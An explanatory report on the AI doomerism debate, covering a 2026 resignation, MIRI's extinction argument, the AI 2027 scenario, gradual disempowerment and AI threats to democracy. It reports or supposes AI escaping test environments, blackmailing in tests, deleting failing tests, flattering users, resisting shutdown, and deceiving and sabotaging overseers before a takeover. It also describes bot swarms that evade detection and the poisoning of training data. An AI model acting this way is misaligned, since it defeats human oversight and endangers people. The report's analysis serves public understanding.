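# The AI doomerism debate: predictions of AI dominance, the end of democracy, and coexistence

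## What AI doomerism means and how the argument began

"AI doomerism" is a usually hostile term for the belief that artificial intelligence will probably lead to catastrophe. People use it for at least three predictions: that AI will kill humanity, that it will take power from humanity, and that it will destroy democracy. Specialists have argued over the danger for at least twenty years. The argument reached its largest audience in September 2026, after a resignation at a leading AI company.

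### September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on the social platform X. He wrote that both Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. Coxon had worked on pretraining rather than on a safety team. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, and Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* quotes him as having spent three years on it at the two companies. Huamani (2026) reported in *'Gambling with our lives'* that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

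Much of the alarm came from the replies, because the people who wrote them still worked at Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reprinted two of them. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend), wrote that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and conceded that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another research lead, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could come within a few years, and that senior staff generally worried more than junior staff.

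Coxon described what his colleagues think could happen by 2030, while Hubinger gave his own odds for the period up to 2036. Both statements are judgments rather than measurements. Axios wrote that warnings this vague are "impossible to validate or appraise", but also considered it reckless to ignore people who see models before their release. The posts are good evidence of what researchers at a leading company believe, but much weaker evidence that the researchers are right.

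Rebuttals arrived within hours. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that many readers took Hubinger's reply for either a blunder or "fear marketing", since Anthropic was weeks away from a share offering that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had quit two months before any of his equity vested and so gained nothing from a higher valuation, which clears him of that motive more than it clears the colleagues who stayed. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, thought the resignation was nothing new, because former lab employees had made such claims before, and found the replies from current staff more shocking. Forlini (2026), who covers AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon never explained what anyone was supposed to do about it. By then the post had passed 150 million views.

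In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) asked why Coxon's warning spread when two earlier ones did not. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a nearly identical complaint and drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril", and drew about 1 million in two days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mostly to timing. By September 2026, at least 71% of Americans in two polls opposed a data centre in their area, so Coxon's warning reached an audience that already disliked the industry. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true and false claims equally well, so the size of Coxon's audience, which soon included senators of both parties, is not evidence that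 he is right.

### Superintelligence and alignment

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes a nearer threshold in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He defines "powerful AI" as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can do whatever a person working remotely can do through a computer, and it can work on a task alone for days or weeks. Its owner can run millions of copies, each working at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

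In Coxon's post, "self-improving" refers to a loop in which AI does the research that produces the next, more capable AI. Pessimists fear the loop because it could run faster than people can follow or correct it.

Alignment is hard because developers train a model rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. They start with a vast body of human writing, then train the model further towards the conduct they want. Amodei compares the process to growing something rather than building it. He lists deception, blackmail, flattery of users and cheating by hacking software environments among the unwanted behaviours that researchers have already seen. A model can also behave well in testing and differently elsewhere, so good test results are only partly reassuring. Hubinger admitted that nobody at his company knew how to make today's methods good enough for a system far cleverer than its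 overseers.

Alignment also doesn't settle the political question of who should control AI, because a system that faithfully does what its owner intends could serve a dictator as well as anyone else.

### Where "doomer" and "P(doom)" come from

The first people known as doomers were worried about oil. By 2008 the word was current on internet forums about "peak oil", the moment when world production would begin to fall for good, and it meant someone who expected society to collapse soon afterwards. Some people happily called themselves doomers. One of them, a Canadian named Paul Chefurka, ran a website that advised readers to modify their homes for the apocalypse and to consider having no children. In 2018 users of the message board 4chan turned the doomer into a cartoon of a man in his twenties, with a dark beanie and a cigarette, who had stopped trying. The word reached a wider public a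 year later, in the quarrel over a New Yorker essay in which Jonathan Franzen argued that it was too late to avert climate catastrophe.

The climate scientist Michael Mann objected at the time that "doomist framing" leads to the same inaction as climate denial. Amodei similarly calls the belief in inevitable AI doom self-fulfilling. This objection fits AI doomers less well than climate doomers, since most of the people critics call AI doomers are campaigning for regulation and have not given up. The term had fully spread to AI by June 2023, when The Atlantic published Matteo Wong's article "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy".

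"P(doom)" is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, from the standard notation P(x) for the probability of x. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum for people interested in reasoning and the future of AI. For years it was half-joking shorthand among the forum's users and AI researchers. It spread in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists began to give their own figures in public.

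The figures are hard to compare because "doom" has no agreed meaning, and speakers often don't say what period they have in mind or whether they are assuming that someone builds superintelligence. For example, Fortune's *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. Days earlier, he had written that there was about a 50% chance of humanity irreversibly spoiling its future within ten years of building powerful AI. Both numbers circulate as Christiano's P(doom), although they refer to different outcomes.

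Axios observed that inside a lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while to everyone else it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance of disaster with the next generation of aircraft. Some pessimists also dislike the habit of quoting such numbers. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, scornfully describes people "ghoulishly trading p(doom) numbers at parties" when even 5% ought to be cause for extreme alarm.

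### From the 2023 statement to the autumn of 2026

The public quarrel began in the spring of 2023. More than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause in AI development, and in May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google to speak freely about the danger. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy non-profit, published the Statement on AI Risk. Its single sentence says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed it, along with his fellow Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio, more than 100 professors of AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

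The sentence contains no probability, date or policy, which helps explain how so many people could sign it and limits what a signature proves. The security technologist Bruce Schneier signed it, but he also published an essay against the "doomsaying" of a tech elite with enormous power over the conversation. Other critics suspected the companies of public relations. Others, including the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, argued that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from the harm AI does now, which has become known as the distraction argument.

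Two opposing texts appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 and then wipes out humanity, while *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI to electricity. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that September. In August, Soares had told Wong (2025), in an interview for *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that "we've run out of time" to put sufficient safeguards in place. The subtitle of Wong's article, which came two years after his "decoy" article, described such voices as "harder to dismiss".

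Opinion in Washington was moving the other way. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users that month, and David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI adviser, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the opening of a December 2025 feature for MIT Technology Review, drew on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, but they had not changed their minds about the danger. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

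By early 2026, people were talking less about AI doom. Amodei wrote in January that attention had shifted from AI's risks to its opportunities, even though the real danger was considerably closer than in 2023. In March, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) explained the lull by saying that people had started using AI for work, for school and to plan their children's birthday parties, and had "just stopped talking about the end of the world".

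The quiet lasted until summer, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed within about a week of each other that some of their models had escaped from test environments and got into real computer systems without permission, as Huamani reported. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Coxon's post came two months later. The next day Christiano, newly appointed to OpenAI's board, wrote that he expects people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they build it without more robust alignment. Sacks had based his conclusion on one underwhelming product, and a year of rapid gains in AI's autonomy and hacking ability had made it outdated.

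### Three predictions

"Doom" covers several futures, and much of the confusion in September came from treating them as one. Extinction means people die out. AI dominance means AI systems end up in charge. This could happen through a takeover, in which they seize control against human wishes, or through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as institutions increasingly rely on AI instead of people. The end of democracy means free elections, civil liberties and limits on rulers disappear, which could happen even if every AI system followed its instructions.

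A person can expect extinction without expecting AI to rule. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths to catastrophe, in one of which people use powerful AI as a weapon. Someone whose main fear is that a terrorist group will use AI to design a pathogen is imagining mass death caused by people who control the AI.

AI dominance would not necessarily involve anyone's death, and not everyone who expects it sees it as a misfortune. Qureshi, summarising a podcast interview of July 2026, describes a small group of AI researchers with "successionist-lite" views, who are indifferent to a future in which AIs run things or would prefer one.

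People can also fear for democracy without predicting AI dominance. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, blames the loudest pessimists for overselling generative AI, and argues that their melodrama draws attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfakes. A reader who agrees with him can believe that AI-made falsehoods will ruin elections and still regard imminent superintelligence as a fantasy. Amodei describes a different threat to democracy, a scenario in which a dictator owns the "country of geniuses" and uses it to dominate everyone else.

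The three are partly connected. If AI systems governed and no human could overrule them, democracy would be over by definition, even if its ceremonies survived. But the end of democracy would not imply that AI governed, and evidence that AI damages elections is very little help in judging whether it will kill anyone.

### Who rejects the label

Hardly anyone in the field calls themselves a "doomer". The anthropologist Spencer Kaplan, who studied AI safety circles in the San Francisco Bay Area, told TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism* that he had never heard a member describe themselves that way. Most prefer to say that they work on AI safety. The word is more common among accelerationists, who hold that faster AI development is better and that slowing it does more harm than good. Brian Green, a technology ethicist, described it to TechTarget as "basically a group signifier", a way of showing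 which side the speaker is on. According to Qureshi's summary, it has become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley.

Amodei's case shows how imprecise the word is. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, reported a July 2025 interview in which Amodei said, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer", and dismissed as "nonsense" some doomers' argument that nobody can build AI safely. His 2026 essay tells readers to avoid doomerism, by which he means both a belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused him of posing as the reasonable man between two extremes while attacking anyone who speaks too plainly. Yet Amodei himself gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly".

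Whether that makes Amodei a doomer depends on the definition. *What is an "AI doomer"?* distinguishes people who think extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, including many researchers and heads of AI companies, from those who think it is highly probable, such as Yudkowsky. Amodei fits in the first group and rejects the second group's view.

"Pessimist" is a plainer word, and people can use it for an opponent without insulting them. But it also describes Gebru, who is deeply pessimistic about AI yet dismisses predictions of extinction. This report therefore uses the word only for someone who gives catastrophe from AI a substantial probability. Hubinger, who estimates more than 10% within a decade, is a pessimist in this sense, and so is Yudkowsky, who estimates more than 95%.

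## The case that AI will destroy or displace humanity

The best-known argument that AI will kill everyone comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the New York Times bestseller list in October 2025 and divided reviewers. It relies heavily on parables, and one of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable. A group at MIRI wrote a separate essay, *The Problem*, posted in February 2025. It makes the same case in numbered steps, so it is easier to examine.

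The essay has four premises: AI ability will not stop at the human level, a superintelligence will act as though it has goals, those goals will be the wrong ones, and an AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

### The extinction argument

MIRI expects AI to pass through the human range of ability quickly and keep improving. Its main example is the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Another program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and played better than any human after three days. MIRI also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that developers can sometimes enlarge an AI just by connecting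 more chips.

This is the best supported of the four premises, although MIRI overstated the speed. When it reposted *The Problem* on LessWrong in August 2025, a reader objected to the claim that as soon as AI can do something at all, it "vastly outstrips" any human. That was false of chess, essay writing and computer code, where AI took years to go from beginner to expert. Someone defending the essay agreed that the passage was "decidedly hyperbolic". Another reader thought language models were levelling off at "a pretty disappointing peak", a view that has held up less well than the first objection. In November 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning had convinced industry insiders that superintelligence was imminent.

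MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps changing the world until it gets a particular long-term result. The system need not have desires or feelings. The chess program Stockfish has none, yet it keeps searching for a way to win whatever its opponent tries. Long, complicated tasks go wrong in ways nobody can plan for, so only a system that adapts and persists will finish them. Companies want AI that finishes such tasks, and they train it to do so.

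An AI is more likely to reach a goal if it keeps running, nobody changes the goal, and it has plenty of money, computers and influence. Almost any goal therefore gives it a reason to resist shutdown or retraining and to gather power, a pattern that philosophers call instrumental convergence. One LessWrong reader, who studies the inner workings of language models, thought this was far removed from practice, because engineers run an AI agent inside a sealed software container and can stop it with a button. That objection was stronger in 2025, before escapes from test environments came to light in the summer of 2026.

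The argument depends mostly on the claim that the AI's goals will be wrong. MIRI divides alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means picking a goal that would still be safe if a very capable AI pursued it to the limit. Inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the AI, and MIRI considers this the more basic problem. MIRI thinks developers are a long way from being able to give an AI a goal of their choosing, even a badly chosen one.

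The main support for this is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection optimized humans only for passing on their genes, but people came to want other things, such as sweet and fatty food. Those tastes were good guides to nutrition until people invented junk food. MIRI expects training to work similarly, leaving an AI with stand-ins for the intended goal that match it in training but diverge from it later. Good test results would not show that an AI had the intended goal, because a clever enough system would behave well until it had a real opportunity to take over. Developers would have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time an AI is strong enough to take over.

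MIRI claims that an AI whose goals had nothing to do with people would kill them without malice. It could put human bodies, farmland and sunlight to other uses, and humans are the only species that might build a rival superintelligence. Even an AI that ignored people could make the planet uninhabitable within months by building self-replicating factories that pour out heat and waste.

MIRI suggests picturing, as a lower bound on AI's abilities, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, completing about two hundred years of thought a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would slow them down, but it still compares a conflict between AI and humanity to one between a 21st-century army and an 11th-century one. It also rejects the hope that AI would keep people around as trading partners, because people did not keep trading with horses after they invented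 the car.

The most interesting objection on LessWrong was that the world will contain hundreds of competing AI designs, and that markets and institutions can restrain self-interested agents, as they do now. Some readers replied that copies of the same scheming model would cooperate far better than human rivals do. Others thought superhuman firms could legally take everything people own through clever advertising, small print and lobbying. That scenario is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a sudden massacre or anything in MIRI's essay.

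The claim about wrong goals, as MIRI states it, is the weakest premise. There is good evidence that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic doesn't. But a probability of extinction above 90% requires something close to the claim that alignment will almost certainly fail, which doesn't follow from nobody knowing how to do it. For four premises to hold together with a probability of 90%, each needs a probability of about 97% on average, given the ones before it. MIRI's confidence rests partly on the argument that most goals an AI could have would be bad for people. But training does not pick goals at random. It pushes a model towards human writing and human approval, and the dispute is over how deeply this shapes the model's goals. Someone who gives wrong goals even odds and accepts the other premises still ends up with a chance of extinction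 not far below 50%.

### AI 2027 as a worked example

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned these ideas into a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and Scott Alexander is a blogger. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads the field by a few months and focuses on building AI that speeds up AI research.

In Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario, the loop starts in early 2026, when a model called Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in early 2027, and China steals it. By the middle of that year, OpenBrain is automating most of its research and moving ten times faster than it would unaided. It then creates Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human.

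The rest of the scenario depends on AI improving quickly. Its forecast up to the end of 2026 mostly extends existing trends, but it describes 2027 as much harder to predict. Its median estimate was that AI would go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating all humans at all tasks within that year, though this might take five times as long. Five years would change the scenario, because researchers would have time to study systems of roughly human ability and use them for safety work. One of MIRI's critics on LessWrong estimated that a window of even three years makes an AI takeover about a third as likely.

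Part of the loop now exists. Anthropic has said that Claude wrote over 90% of its codebase in September 2026 and is speeding up work on the next model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Writing code is only part of research, so the figure does not imply a tenfold speed-up or any other specific multiple.

The story also depends on an AI deceiving its developers. Agent-4's goals have drifted from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it. It pretends to be obedient while undermining the people who check its work and preparing to build a successor that will serve Agent-4 rather than the company. Researchers find evidence of this, but it is not conclusive, and China is only months behind. OpenBrain's overseers have to decide whether to slow down, and the scenario has a separate ending for each choice.

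In the "race" ending, they press on. Agent-5 makes itself indispensable to the government and the military. The American and Chinese AIs then negotiate a peace in which both countries accept a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which actually serves the AIs. Consensus-1 covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle, it infects most of them with biological weapons that spread without symptoms, then triggers the weapons all at once.

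In this scenario, the deception has to last more than two years, among people who have already caught one of these systems lying. That isn't impossible, given the fear of China and the money AI is making for everyone by then, but people would have to be very gullible.

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, disputed the final step instead. He argued that if AI can design such weapons, AI can also build defences against them, and he asked what happens when both sides have "AI superpowers". His argument works only if people still control the AI that runs the defences, and in the race ending they no longer do by 2030.

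AI Futures Project has since revised the dates, and the scenario's single dominant company now looks like a simplification. The 2026 follow-up, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, starts instead with three leading American companies racing one another. More competitors could mean that more AIs monitor each other, but also that no company can slow down by itself.

### Does the argument predict anything?

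In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book and consider the whole approach closer to theology than to science. The three are founders of Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they acknowledge a stake in the debate because their critics say that their work will destroy the world.

Barnett and colleagues' central complaint is that no observation seems to count against Yudkowsky and Soares's theory. In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Millions of people use AI every day and find it friendly, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers trained it to act that way, so its friendliness is little evidence of its real motives. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office.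 The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, they argue, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

In the book's online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares cite six kinds of incident as evidence that AIs have alien drives. They include a Claude model resorting to blackmail in a test, another cheating on coding tasks, ChatGPT flattering its users, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues consider this behaviour humanlike, since Hitler was human and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

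The pseudonymous writer S.K. answered them line by line in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, pointing to the fixation on spirals that one version of ChatGPT developed and noting that hardly anyone would start playing Hitler because of an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims. S.K. also argued that human motives would be little comfort, given what humans have done to each other. This last point matters more, because a person with ordinary selfish motives who became superintelligent would endanger everyone else. The argument can therefore hold even if an AI's motives are not alien.

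Barnett and colleagues make a stronger case against the analogy with evolution. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas training directly adjusts every connection in an AI's network. They argue that training is therefore more like a child's upbringing, which has fairly predictable results. For example, people raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will usually condemn it too. S.K. replied that people raised to condemn extramarital sex still have affairs. Both have a point, since upbringing usually works but sometimes fails badly. That is a reason to worry about AI, but a poor basis for near-certainty that it will destroy or displace humanity.

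They also see no reason to believe in a first critical try, because there is a long middle stretch between a powerless AI and one that could conquer the world. They place Microsoft in that stretch, since nobody could easily shut it down but it could not wipe out humanity either. They expect developers to observe and fix problems along the way, as developers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by comparing AIs to captive dragons. They argue that it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up fast or slowly, because once they are big enough they will "look at each other and nod and then roast you".

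The LessWrong discussion of MIRI's essay came closer to a testable claim. A critic there agreed that nobody can safely test what an AI does once it is able to take over, but denied that this makes failure likely, comparing it to a machine built in America, which usually works in Australia too. Reward hacking is when an AI games its score instead of doing the task. If fixes for it kept working as models grew, the critic would expect them to hold through roughly another tenfold increase in computing power. An opponent replied that the fixes were already failing, because a Claude model was deleting software tests it could not pass.

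That exchange shows that the charge of unfalsifiability is only partly fair. In its essay, MIRI expects that in the years before superintelligence, AI will become more tenacious as it gets better at long tasks, and better at deceiving the people who evaluate it. Researchers can look for both. But people who trust ordinary engineering also expect plenty of misbehaviour along the way, so a new incident rarely favours one side. MIRI's case would be stronger if old fixes repeatedly failed in new models, and weaker if they kept working.

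No one can test whether an AI that could take over would actually do so until it is too late for the answer to matter. *Thoughts on likelihood of existential risks*, a response to the Mechanize essay, grants that arguments for likely extinction are unfalsifiable and have little evidence behind them, but adds that this does not make them wrong. It says the answer depends on a reader's starting assumptions and on how much they trust theory over experience. Defenders of MIRI add that the prediction that superintelligence will turn out fine cannot be tested in advance either. These arguments are a fair reason to take the danger seriously, but they do not justify a probability above 90%, because someone who cannot test the decisive step has little basis for being that sure of it.

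### Gradual disempowerment

The scenarios so far all involve an AI turning on people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why economies, cultures and governments serve people even as well as they do, a question that rarely comes up. They argue that this is partly because people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but mostly because the systems have always needed people in order to function. Nobody notices how much this need protects people, because nobody has seen a society without it. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, the systems will no longer need people, and people will lose that protection.

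Competition drives the process in the economy. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of American GDP, and for over a century about 60% of GDP has gone to labour. People determine what firms produce by spending their wages. A company that lets AI make its decisions will outcompete one that waits for human approval, and as AI replaces workers, households lose the income that gave them their influence. People might still live comfortably on benefits or investments while having less and less say in what the economy is for. In the worse version, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and they cannot afford necessities even though the world is richer than ever. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in such an economy to cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

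Culture has a similar safeguard because ideas have always needed people to carry them. An ideology that destroyed its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, which removes that safeguard. They also supply affection and patience that many people struggle to find elsewhere, so people will have their own reasons to let AI into their lives.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight, and historians have linked the growth of political rights to those needs. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil revenue rather than taxes and tend to listen less to their citizens. They suggest that a government living on taxes from AI companies would do the same. It would also have less to fear from its people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but an automated security force would not, and AI surveillance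 could stop a revolt before it began. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the government does.

The obvious remedies tend to move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost a job to AI, people come to depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in extinction if people eventually lacked the means to feed themselves, and they say no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

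This case is stronger than MIRI's in that it requires no sudden leap in ability and no scheming machine, only firms and governments following incentives they already have. Its weakness is that it assumes everyone else stays passive. Jedlička (2026) objected in *Why do we need social singularity?* that in such scenarios every feedback makes matters worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have fought over new technologies, and the opposition to data centres shows that they are already fighting over AI.

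Kulveit and colleagues answer that people and countries that hold back will lose out to those that do not. The disagreement is therefore about whether governments can agree to hold back together. Jedlička thinks the biggest upheavals may come from conflicts that people start because they expect superintelligence, possibly before it exists.

### Those who think it has happened, and those who would welcome it

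Some writers think the loss has already happened. In *The AI Apocalypse Is Already Here*, Conti (2026) calls generative AI "a moral and cosmological cataclysm". Until a few years ago humans were the only beings who used language as we do, and now they share it with machines that can outthink them in many fields. Conti believes this is making people less free and less virtuous whatever happens next, and that sharing out AI's profits or changing its owners would not help. He also calls for a movement to keep humanlike AI out of much of civil society and to end the pursuit of superintelligence, which would be pointless if people had already lost the power to decide. He thinks humans have lost their special status, which is a serious claim but a different one from AI dominance.

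The historian Yuval Noah Harari most fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more, although there will still be "clouds and trees and cats" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). People could lose control this way even while they formally remained in charge of every institution.

A much smaller group thinks that AI should eventually take over. Its most active advocate is Dan Faggella, an American entrepreneur and podcast host who runs the AI research firm Emerj. He argues that humanity should aim to produce a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and so morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life. In his view, a successor must be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value, so a superintelligence that only covered the Earth with factories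 would not qualify. Yet he agrees with the pessimists that governments should restrain the race between AI companies, in his case because he doubts that the race will produce a worthy successor.

The moral argument for letting AI replace humanity is that value does not depend on species. If future minds could have richer experiences than ours, preferring our own kind forever looks like prejudice. One can accept that and still oppose replacement, because nobody has a test for whether a machine is conscious, and making way for one could hand the world to something that experiences nothing. Billions of the people who would be replaced have also never heard of the idea, so they cannot have consented to it.

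Elon Musk sounds more resigned than enthusiastic. According to Mills, he has said for over a decade that superintelligence will leave humans "like pet Labradors". He backs technology that would connect brains to computers so that people can keep up.

### The dispute over ceding decisions to AI

On 25 November 2026 Mills reported for Axios that people at Anthropic commonly think a superintelligent AI should be allowed to make some decisions in humanity's place. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority safely rather than fight to keep it. The reasoning resembles a familiar argument about self-driving cars, that once AI is demonstrably better at preventing deaths, insisting on human control leads to more deaths. Mills also cited an old product slide, made public through a lawsuit,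 that described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

Some of the evidence came from Dario Amodei's public remarks. In February he told the New York Times that people would want AI to make decisions on which lives or safety depend. He argued that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their enemies deploy them first. He also imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to humans. In a 2024 essay he raised the possibility of an economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But Mills also quoted him as saying there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even where humans make worse decisions, and a spokesperson said that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

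Rivals had been objecting to the idea for weeks. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei answered the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reported that he distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it carry out a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often desirable. He also suggested slowing or stopping some uses, including AI that builds more powerful AI with too little supervision. He accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kind of products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed,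 according to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Those remarks do not show that he wants AI to rule. Most of them concern tasks, which his distinction covers. The passage about distributing resources fits that distinction less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, but he presented it as one possibility and said the choices could derive from human values. Unnamed sources cannot establish how many of his employees hold the view, or how strongly. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told Mills that it is "an extraordinarily common view in AI safety circles" but added that people don't always think it's good, so many of those who expect a handover may dread it.

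If Kulveit and colleagues are right, Amodei's distinction is less secure than it looks. A society could refuse to let AI govern and still automate so many individual tasks, each for a good reason, that its citizens ended up with no leverage over anything, even though nobody had voted for that result. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a related complaint about the present in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. Lovely asks whether any public would choose to build a technology meant to replace its own labour, and points out that no public has been asked. In September Amodei told CBS that a combination of democratic governments might share in overseeing the technology, and that arranging this would be "the work of years", though he has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2027.

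## The case that AI will end democracy

Most of the arguments that AI will end democracy assume that AI does what its users want. The danger comes from who those users are, or from what citizens and officials stop doing for themselves. Three of the four main arguments concern AI that already exists, and only the one about coups assumes far more capable systems. People who disagree completely about superintelligence can therefore share a fear for democracy. For example, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularised the idea of an AI takeover, and the AI sceptic Gary Marcus co-authored an article in *Science* about fake citizens online.

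### Fake citizens

Faking a popular movement online used to take a large staff. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue that one person could now do it with a "swarm" of thousands of AI agents. Each agent keeps its own identity and memory. Together they work towards a shared aim in different voices and adjust to responses, with very little human supervision. Older networks of fake accounts posted the same text at the same time, which is how platforms usually catch them. Agents in a swarm can vary their slang, posting hours and profile pictures.

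The operator first maps a social network to find communities that might be open to a message. The agents join those communities and stay, where they test versions of the message on real readers and spread whichever works best. Because the agents seem to belong to different political camps, their agreement looks like a consensus across party lines. People take their opinions from those around them more than from evidence, so some change their minds and pass the message on to friends. A crowd can judge better than an expert only if its members judge independently, and Schroeder and colleagues consider that independence essential to democracy.

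The damage continues even after people realize that much of what they see may be fake. They stop trusting strangers and retreat into private groups or follow only celebrities and official accounts, so ordinary citizens lose their audience. Some accuse real people of being bots. Swarms could also harass journalists and politicians until they leave public life. In the most extreme case, persistent doubt about courts and electoral commissions could lead the public to accept a postponed election. Schroeder and colleagues mostly predict, though, that democracy will decline rather than collapse.

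Some of this is already happening. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes the same articles on hundreds of websites that hardly anyone visits. It seems to be trying to get them into AI training data so that future chatbots will repeat its claims.

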